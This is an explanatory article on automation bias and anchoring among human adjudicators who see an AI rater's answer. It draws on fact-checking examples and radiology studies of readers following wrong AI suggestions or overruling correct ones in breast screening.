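# Anchoring and persuasion of adjudicators who see an AI rater's answer or rationale

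## What does an adjudicator do, and what would make the decision independent?

An AI rater is a model that assigns a label, score or verdict to an item, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a scan shows cancer. Organisations that use AI raters usually want to know how often the raters are right, so they have people rate some of the same items and compare the results. When the model and the person disagree, a better-informed reviewer, called the adjudicator, often decides between them. In medical screening, this step is called arbitration or consensus discussion. The adjudicator's decision then becomes the reference label, which is treated as correct when someone scores the raters.

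Adjudicators often see the AI's answer, and sometimes its reasons, before they decide. If this influences their decision, the reference label partly reflects the answer it is supposed to check.

### One disputed sentence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample output from the paper's fact-checking model for a chatbot claim like "strawberries are a good source of vitamin C". The model splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily value. It searches the web, picks out quotations, and gives a short reason and a verdict for each claim. For the second claim, the reason is that adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. The overall verdict is "accurate", with 95% confidence.

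Now suppose a human rater marks the sentence "inaccurate". This rater is invented, but the objection is plausible. According to the first quotation in the model's list of evidence, the vitamin C content of strawberries is highly variable, generally 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The 58.8 mg figure lies outside that range, and at the low end of the range, 100 g would cover an eighth of the daily need. The range doesn't appear in the model's written reasons.

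So the sentence goes to an adjudicator, perhaps a nutritionist. Whoever designs the process has to choose what she sees:

- The sentence alone, with the conversation it came from. She does her own research and may not know that anyone disagreed.
- Both answers without names. With only two possible labels, this tells her that there was a disagreement and nothing else.
- Both answers, and which rater gave which.
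- The AI's confidence, here 95%.
- The AI's evidence: quotations and links, with no verdict attached.
- The AI's full rationale, that is, its written reasons, ending in its verdict.

Blinding means withholding any of the AI's answer, its reasons, or who gave which answer. The choice of what to withhold can matter a good deal, even for one sentence about fruit. The nutritionist never sees the range of 5 to 50 mg if she reads only the rationale, but it is the first thing she sees if she reads only the evidence.

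### Three ways the AI's answer can move the verdict

Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value that the judge saw beforehand. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. Groups shown 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and groups shown 65 gave a median estimate of 45. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

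The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little.

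Adjudication differs from the wheel experiment in two ways. The wheel carried no information, so any movement towards its number was a mistake, but an AI rater that is right nine times out of ten is informative, and an adjudicator who only wants to be right should give its answer some weight. Adjudicators also mostly choose between labels, whereas participants in the wheel experiment estimated numbers. The term "anchoring" therefore fits most directly where the adjudicator has to give a score.

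Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or without looking for any. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. People make a commission error when they act on a machine's directive without checking it or despite other information, as with a false alarm. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine missed it.

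Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simulated flying task, some of whom had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so an aid can raise average performance even when people do badly in the cases where it fails.

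Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both errors on a task closer to expert review. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for invented patients, with one prescribing error planted in each case. The students missed the planted error in 49.1% of cases without computer alerts, and in 77.8% when the alert system was running but failed to flag it. They left out a safe drug in 7.4% of cases without alerts and in 64.3% after a false alarm. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In a mammogram experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%.

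For the fact-checking adjudicator, a commission error occurs when the AI marks a true sentence "inaccurate" and she accepts that label. An omission error occurs when the AI fails to flag a false sentence and she does not look for the error. Unlike the students, she has the protection of a human rater who has already objected. Omission errors may well be rarer in adjudication than in a cockpit or on a hospital ward for this reason, so it would be rash to assume that these percentages apply to her.

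Persuasion is a change of mind that reasons produce, and it can be legitimate. If the nutritionist leans towards "inaccurate", follows the AI's link to the food database, checks the figure and switches, the process has worked, because she has learned a fact and could defend her verdict without mentioning the AI. The same switch would be worrying if an equally fluent case for the opposite verdict would have persuaded her just as much, because her verdict would then depend on which case she happened to read.

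Such opposing cases are easy to get. Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence, and in one experiment they showed raters two of its outputs, one arguing for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Other raters saw only search results and quotations, which helped them where the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdicts did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. This is over-reliance, which means doing worse than one would have done alone because the AI was wrong. Under-reliance means staying wrong although the AI's answer was right.

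### A definition of independence

Call the item X, its true answer T, the AI's output M and the adjudicator's verdict V. The verdict is independent of the AI if, for every possible output m,

P(V = v | X = x, T = t, M = m) = P(V = v | X = x, T = t).

An adjudicator's decision is independent of the AI's output if, given the item and its true answer, the chance of each verdict is the same whatever the AI's output was. If the nutritionist has a 30% chance of ruling "inaccurate" when the AI's answer is "accurate", she must also have a 30% chance of ruling "inaccurate" when the AI's answer is "inaccurate".

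We can ask what would have happened had the AI answered differently on the same sentence, because these models' outputs vary from run to run. Jain and colleagues computed their model's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority, so 95% means that about one usable run in twenty gave the other answer. An experimenter can also show different adjudicators different answers for the same sentence.

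This definition of independence does not require accuracy, so an adjudicator who decides by coin toss meets it. The nutritionist who switched after checking the database did not decide independently, but the switch probably improved the decision.

The independence condition has to include the item because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose that half the items are easy and half are hard. The AI and the adjudicator each err on 5% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones, and neither sees the other's answer. Each is then wrong on 25% of items overall. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong together on 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, of items. The actual figure is half of 0.05² plus half of 0.45², or 10.25%. The adjudicator is therefore wrong on 41% of the items that the AI got wrong and on about 20% of those it got right. This gap looks like deference, but it comes entirely from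 differences in item difficulty.

Real data show the same overlap. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and AI judgments on 3,957 items, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three people who never saw any AI output were wrong on 63% of the items that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, against 24% of those it got right. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap as excess joint error:

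P(both wrong) − P(human wrong) × P(AI wrong).

Here that comes to 22.0% minus 13.0%, or 9 percentage points, before anyone has influenced anyone.

They also had raters do the same items after seeing up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right, so overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% to 61.7%). By the same formula, the excess joint error grows from 9 points to about 14. Because the items were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the extra five points. The obvious explanation is that the candidate answers influenced the raters, but this isn't proven. The two conditions used different people, and Shi and colleagues could not confirm that they were randomly assigned. They also scored everyone against Sonnet's standalone answers, which may differ from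 the candidates a rater saw.

Two raters can also make the same errors because they share a blind spot, and blinding does not prevent this. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares AI judges that grade other models' answers, planned a second human pass over the disputed items but used a language model instead. The paper warns that this model may share failure modes with the judges under study, so its agreement with the human annotator is not evidence that it is independent of those judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) keeps models out of the labelling for much the same reason, because a judge that shares a blind spot with the labeller is scored as if it had no blind spot. A model that never saw the AI rater's output could therefore satisfy the equation above and still be a poor check on that output.

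### Validating the rater and getting the label right

People adjudicate either to find out how accurate the AI rater is or to get the best possible label for an item, because a patient needs a diagnosis or a dataset needs correcting. Most of the disagreement about what adjudicators should see seems to come from confusing these two purposes.

When an adjudicator's verdict is used to validate an AI rater, the AI's answer should not influence it. If adjudicators lean towards that answer, the AI will appear more accurate than it is. *JEV-as-a-Judge* uses a strict blind design to prevent this. Annotators saw the question, the candidate responses in a swapped order and, on one of the benchmarks, the evidence, but not the existing label or either judge's output. On 69 items from the benchmark JudgeBench where the judges JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, the human annotator sided with GPT-6 57 times and with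 JEV once. Deference to the more famous model can't explain this result, because the annotator couldn't know which judge had favoured which response.

Validation is another reason to look beyond the disagreements. The registered plan for *A Judge Should Know What Changed* was to have two annotators label the items and a third arbitrate where they differed. Instead, all three labelled every item without seeing each other's labels, which makes it possible to tell systematic disagreement from noise. An arbiter who sees only disputed items also misses those where both raters agree on a wrong label.

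If the aim is the best label, withholding information from the adjudicator is harder to justify. A nutritionist who is given only the sentence might not find the 58.8 mg figure or the range that casts doubt on it. For this purpose, her verdict can depend on the AI's output as long as that makes her right more often.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) follows this open approach with datasets for detecting hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up. When the dataset's label and two models (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did not all agree, two human adjudicators reviewed the item and could see the original label and both models' reasons. They worked separately, then discussed the item. If they still disagreed, a majority vote among five labels (the original, the two models' and their own two) decided the outcome.

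With a yes-or-no label, if the two adjudicators disagree and the two models agree, that rule always adopts the models' answer, whatever the original label was. The models' two votes and one adjudicator's make three of five. This is a defensible way to break ties when the goal is a better dataset, since the models may well be right more often than the old labels. But the title is about the models' own performance, and if the new labels are then used to score the same two models, both will be correct by construction on every such item.

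## Do expert reviewers follow an AI's answer when it is wrong?

Most of the evidence comes from radiology. The field is well suited to this question because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows who was right about a scan, and many radiologists already read scans with an AI's marks on the screen. In most of the experiments, radiologists followed wrong answers fairly often. The exact rate is harder to determine because some of the best-known figures come from experiments with no unaided reading for comparison.

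### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that they believed was an AI's. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

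| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion for every reading, and the two columns cover different mammograms. The gap in each row therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones, and can't be read as a fall in accuracy. If the inexperienced readers would have graded half of the 12 mammograms correctly by themselves, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points. If they would have graded only 30% correctly, because those mammograms happened to be hard, the drop was about 10 points.

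Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap in accuracy between mammograms with correct suggestions and those with wrong ones. If it did, very experienced radiologists would misgrade the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions more than half the time even without seeing a suggestion, in a collection where inexperienced and very experienced readers otherwise do about equally well. The errors also tended towards the suggested grades. When the suggested grade was too high, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on Dratsch and colleagues' measure of bias, against 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. So the suggestions did influence these radiologists, but the experiment doesn't show how many mammograms they would have graded correctly without the wrong suggestions.

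### The same scans with and without AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read the same 60 mammograms with and without AI. They read them first without AI, then six weeks later with marks from Lunit, a commercial product that highlighted any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

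Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the typical reader caught 10 (a median of 71%) when reading alone and five or six (39%) with the AI. The cancers were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI marked, median specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Readers who copied the AI would have done worse. In one normal mammogram reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI, but only two did with it, although it had placed three marks on the images. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10, and readers may have taken a 35 as reassurance.

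An order effect could also explain both results. All ten readers did the unaided round first. If they had become less inclined to recall women by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen even without the AI.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI and once without. Each session included one set of scans read with the AI and another read without it, so the order of the sessions cannot account for the results. On half of the scans, the AI raised at least one false alarm, such as a mark on a harmless loop in a vessel.

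The three inexperienced readers were residents with at most a year of neuroradiology. They rated the falsely marked vessels as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings when reading alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see the AI's marks. The count for three board-certified radiologists fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for three neuroradiologists it stayed at 19. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for these vessels 21 times with the AI and 9 times without it, while the other six readers together recommended 15 in each condition. But the AI also raised the residents' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, so they had good reason to pay attention to it.

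The size of the effect also depends on how wrong the AI is. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided and then with AI (*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*). According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one grade, a plausibly small error. When the suggestion came first, the radiologists followed the altered grade in 65 of 180 readings. Some radiologists might have chosen that grade anyway. But when they saw the AI's grade only after their own reading, they gave up a correct first reading in 61 of 180 cases, and those changes are harder to explain without the AI's influence.

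### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models give advice in words and numbers instead of marks on an image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents text reports on 15 invented breast cases. Each report included an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a statement interpreting it. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random.

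Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. On the malignant cases, they were right 23 times out of 25 with sensible estimates and 12 out of 25 with misleading ones. Residents in years four and five, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% with sensible estimates and 89.3% with misleading ones. Because the same cases carried both kinds of estimate, this comparison is fairer than the one in the Dratsch experiment. It still lacks an unaided group, so some of the junior residents' 32-point gap may reflect help from the sensible estimates rather than harm from the misleading ones.

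*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors outside radiology, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o if they wished. This trial, too, compared wrong advice with right advice. The researchers planted serious errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group with the planted errors reasoned significantly worse. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which evidently did not fully protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the course helped at all.

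### What experience protects against

Less experienced readers were more easily misled in all the experiments that compared levels of experience, though the differences and the groups were sometimes small. In the Pesapane experiment, the two least experienced radiologists followed the altered grade in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%, a difference of seven cases out of 60. The very experienced group in the Dratsch experiment had five members, who averaged more than 15 years in the job. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that he was surprised they were affected at all.

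The protection also varies among experts. Wrong answers had almost no effect on the neuroradiologists and the senior residents. But Taib and colleagues' screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, still missed nearly half of the cancers they would have found alone.

Whether experience helps probably depends partly on the kind of error. A neuroradiologist can look at a marked vessel and recognise a harmless loop. A senior resident can see that a high risk estimate doesn't fit a plainly benign report. When the estimates were wrong, senior residents' median confidence in them was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for juniors. But when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to inspect, and experience doesn't help unless the reader keeps searching. The kind of error can't be the full explanation, because the wrong grades in the Dratsch experiment were displayed to very experienced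 readers and still misled them.

Long use of a good AI may even weaken the protection. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that experienced readers used to a reliable system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

### Readers with the final say

All of these doctors saw the AI's output while giving a first opinion, and they had no disagreement between colleagues to resolve. Two other studies come closer to adjudication.

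In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers on the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second readers saw the boxes that a first reader had drawn around suspicious areas. They could delete boxes or add new ones, and their decision was final. The researchers randomized whether the first reader was an AI or one of five radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which.

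Across AI and human first readers, the second readers let 201 of 394 false alarms and 32 of 52 missed cancers stand. They never read the images without the boxes, so they might have made many of these errors anyway. The random assignment does allow a comparison between the AI's errors and people's errors. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that the odds of a second reader overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the AI had made it. Second readers also corrected errors more often when they knew who had read first (19.1% of cases) than when they didn't (13.6%).

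This could be healthy suspicion of the machine, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 29 of 46 false alarms on coarse calcium deposits, which were never cancer in this set. They rejected 81 of 177 on fine calcium deposits and only 9 of 42 on benign masses. Most of the cancers in the set were masses, so the AI's mistakes survived best where they looked most like the real thing. (Suspicion also has a price, since second readers dismissed 13 correct AI flags.)

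The second readers did not fully make up for the AI's weaker first readings. The AI alone correctly cleared 71.5% of healthy cases. After the second reading, this rose to 79.5%, compared with 83.6% when a human had done the first reading.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, included a real consensus discussion. Two radiologists separately read each of 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. If either flagged a mammogram, two of the study's three radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The radiologists did all of this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with the AI's scores and marks visible throughout.

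With the AI, the radiologists recalled 284 of the 379 women with cancer, down from 307, and cleared 326 of the 379 healthy women, up from 255. They made more correct decisions overall, 610 instead of 562, but their sensitivity and specificity both moved towards the AI's. Used alone, the AI had lower sensitivity and higher specificity than the radiologists.

The counts from before the discussion suggest that the AI swayed the individual readings, not the adjudication. Without AI, the readers individually flagged 318 cancers and then dropped 11 of them in discussion. With AI, they flagged 295 and again dropped 11, so the entire loss of 23 cancers arose in the individual readings. The discussions changed very little in either round, perhaps because the same three radiologists had done the first readings. There is therefore good evidence that AI sways first readers, but very little about whether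 it sways a fresh adjudicator who sees two conflicting answers.

### Why a wrong answer moves a good reader

Readers may search less when they expect the AI to have searched already. Taib and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes to test this. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, against 0.47 without AI. On the healthy cases with false marks, their fixations were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Where the AI was right, their fixations did not change, according to a passage from Taib and colleagues that Hall quotes. This counts against the idea that readers had just relaxed by the second round, because relaxed readers should have looked less at everything.

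Still, these differences are tiny, amounting to about 11 pauses instead of 12 over a 25-second reading. One missing pause is a weak explanation for so many missed cancers, unless that pause would have been on the tumour.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Looking at less of the image can therefore be efficient, but it is dangerous when the AI hasn't marked the cancer. Kim and colleagues' readers cut their average time per scan from 179 to 136 seconds with AI. Many assumed that the makers had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and worried little about aneurysms it might have missed.

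The junior residents had every finding written out in a short report, so reduced search cannot explain their results. Some of the AI's influence must come later, when the reader decides what a finding means.

This seems to happen most with doubtful findings. After seeing the AI's output, the two readers in the Al-Bazzaz study changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. They had originally graded 161 of those 168 at 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and only one at 5.

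The readers were often sensible to defer on doubtful findings. They dropped 46 of 202 flags on architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the tissue pattern, and were right in 36 of those cases. They dropped far fewer flags on calcifications, 17 of 215, but 12 of those 17 were in women who had cancer. By these counts, the readers wrongly dropped about the same share of flags for both signs, 5% to 6%, although Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that wrong changes were more common with subtle signs.

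Readers can also follow the AI on findings that did not look doubtful to them at first. In the aneurysm study, most of the vessels whose ratings went up with AI were ones that the same reader had confidently called normal without it. The AI's mark may itself cause a beginner to doubt a vessel they would otherwise call normal.

Some readers defer to the AI without changing their minds about the finding. The residents who graded a case correctly despite a misleading AI estimate still chose the AI's wrong next step 19.4% of the time. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI-marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

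In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents said they sometimes changed a grade because the AI's output showed them something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they gave trust as the reason in 83.4% of cases, according to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. People may defer to other people in the same way. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

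Reduced search probably matters less for an adjudicator, since a human rater has already objected to the AI's answer, but doubt probably matters more, since two competent raters seldom disagree about an obvious case.

### Would the same happen outside the laboratory?

Several of these experiments used invented or altered AI output, including Dratsch and colleagues' study and the study of junior residents, which both used invented suggestions. This let the researchers control the errors, but those errors may not resemble a working product's. The studies by Taib, Kim and Al-Bazzaz used commercial systems, whose own mistakes still influenced readers, though the size of the effect may depend on whether the AI is simulated.

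These readings could not harm any patient, and people may take less care when nothing is at stake. But real stakes might not make them more independent, since legal pressure to follow the AI exists only in real practice. The best evidence from real patients is the Swedish MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The readers may still have followed some of the AI's errors, but the benefits of AI support outweighed any harm from doing so.

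The most serious objection is that half of the women in the Al-Bazzaz study had cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening, which may have changed how the radiologists read even without AI. The original screeners had recalled 232 of the 379 women with cancer and cleared 373 of the 379 healthy women. Without AI, the study's radiologists recalled 307 of the women with cancer but cleared only 255 of the healthy women. They lacked the earlier images and patient histories that the original screeners had, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they had also noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for recall.

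The AI's operators had calibrated it for ordinary screening, and it moved the readers part of the way back towards how they would read in a normal clinic. Some of the cancers that they caught alone but missed with the AI were therefore ones they might also have missed in a normal clinic. The same probably applies to Taib and colleagues' readers, whose set had a similarly high share of cancers, so the fall from 71% to 39% may well overstate the effect in routine screening.

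These test sets also contained far more AI errors than a working system would produce, but a high error rate is normal for an adjudicator. Suppose that an AI and a human rater are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items, and that their errors are unrelated. The AI alone is wrong on 9% of items and the human alone on another 9%, so the AI is wrong in half of the disputes that reach the adjudicator. In its rate of AI errors, her caseload looks more like Taib and colleagues' test set than like ordinary screening.

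## When do adjudicators reject an AI that is right?

Adjudicators can also overrule an AI that is right. In two large breast-screening studies, one in London and one in Stockholm, panels decided between an AI and human readers. Both sets of panels rejected most of the warnings that came from the AI alone or nearly alone. It is hard to tell how often they were wrong to do so, because a woman whom the panel clears gets no further tests, and a missed cancer may take years to show.

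### 8,732 arbitrations in London

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, compared two ways of screening the same women, using old mammograms from two NHS centres. They started with 50,000 women and had 45,602 after exclusions, mostly of mammograms that Google's AI could not handle. The human arm used the two original readers' opinions, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's opinion with the AI's.

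One centre sent a case to arbitration only when the two opinions differed. The other also sent cases in which both readers wanted to recall the woman for more tests. In total, 8,732 cases needed arbitration, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, made a fresh decision on each case.

The pairs first looked at the mammogram and, if available, the one from the previous screening round. In the AI arm, they then saw the first reader's written opinion and a copy of the images with boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The boxes had no scores or explanation. Blinding was impossible because the AI's opinion was on the images and the human's was on paper.

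By the usual standards the pairs did well. The AI had flagged 3,124 healthy women, and the pairs correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them. The AI arm ended with a specificity of 96.8%, against 96.5% in the human arm, and a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0%. (Sensitivity looks low because Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that nobody had seen at screening.)

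But the pairs also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, which are found through symptoms between screening rounds, and 52 were found at the next round. Catching cancers like these, which the ordinary process misses, is the main reason to want an AI as a second reader. Xi and Golden (2026), who work at Google, report in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the AI by itself caught 25% of the interval cancers that the original readers had missed.

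Most of the AI arm's advantage disappeared in arbitration. At least one of the two readers in that arm had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, but 8.8% were still marked for recall after arbitration. In the human arm, the figure fell from 15.4% to 5.9%.

### Did the pairs distrust the AI?

The AI arm's drop from 32.4% to 8.8% of the 136 interval cancers may not reflect prejudice against the machine, because the human arm also lost most of the cancers it had flagged. The AI arm went from 44 to 12 and kept 27%, while the human arm went from 21 to 8 and kept 38%. At the human arm's rate, the AI arm would have kept 17, and a difference of five women could easily be chance.

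The gap is wider for next-round cancers. Pairs kept 19 of 80 (24%) in the AI arm and 13 of 30 (43%) in the human arm. For both kinds of cancer combined, they kept 31 of 124 (25%) and 21 of 51 (41%). That difference is harder to attribute to chance, although the two arms overlap because they share the first reader's flags. Pairs may well have been somewhat more likely to reject the AI's flags than a human's.

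The human readers had flagged only 51 of these cancers between them, though, so at least 73 of the 124 in the AI arm were ones neither reader had marked. Those were presumably fainter, which would bias the comparison against the AI. The comparison is also biased against the human readers, because the original panel had usually already dismissed the interval cancers they flagged. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

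The AI flagged about 105 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, and the pairs overruled it on 80 of them, or 76%. They overruled it on 74% of the healthy women it flagged, so among these women, a rejection carried almost no information about whether there was a cancer. The pairs overruled the AI on only about 4% of the cancers that the original screening had found. They could tell obvious cancers from false alarms, but faint cancers looked to them much like false alarms.

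The AI's boxes often gave the pairs little help. Specialists had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of the 84, none of the AI's boxes was on the cancer. For 24, all the boxes were in the right place. Another 20 had a box on the cancer but also stray boxes elsewhere, and four had several cancers, of which the AI had found one. A pair that saw harmless tissue in a misplaced box was right about the box, but in the tally the AI is correct and the pair is mistaken. Recalling the woman might still have led to the cancer, but the pair had no visible reason to recall her. When Warren and colleagues required the box to be in the right place, the AI's sensitivity fell from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers.

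A fact-checking model can also call a false sentence "inaccurate" for a bad reason. An adjudicator who checks the reason and finds it wrong may reject the correct verdict.

Earlier mammograms probably mattered too. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases, and the AI did not use them. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so a pair that relied on the earlier image had good information that the AI lacked. This reasoning fails when a cancer grows slowly. However, readers said the earlier image had changed their decision in about two-thirds of these cases, only slightly more than the 60% among all AI-arm cases that had one.

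At the end of the study, 21 of the 22 readers answered a survey. Fifteen "somewhat trusted" the AI's information, five trusted it more than that, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcium deposits, and twelve complained that it was unreliable when earlier images existed. Only one reader had used AI before the study, and their training was a ten-minute video, 100 worked examples and a short pilot.

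This lukewarm trust seems about right, since roughly one in eight of the women the AI flagged had cancer, and the share must have been lower where the first reader disagreed. We can't tell from the survey whether distrust caused the errors, because Warren and colleagues did not report whether the more distrustful readers overruled more cancers. Readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of AI-arm cases overall, but that is to be expected because they had just disagreed with it.

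### Consensus discussions in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), tested the same kind of decision on real patients. Two radiologists and a commercial AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' opinions. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers, discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's scores and outlines for every case.

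In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later sorted 5,489 of these discussions by who had raised the flag. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers found divided by the number of women flagged.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
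| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 283 |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman when one radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had. But among the women they recalled, cancer was over six times as common in those whom only the AI had flagged. The radiologist Lars Grimm titled his 2025 editorial on the study *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

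The figures in the first two rows do not prove this, because nobody did further tests on the 1,800 women whom the AI alone flagged and the panels cleared. If all 1,800 were healthy, the panels found every cancer among the women flagged only by the AI, and their low recall rate reflected excellent judgement. If 19 of the 1,800 had cancer, the panels missed half the cancers. The trial would have reported 4.6% and 22% in both cases. A panel that recalls only the few most suspicious women will usually find a high share of cancers among them, whether or not it should have recalled more.

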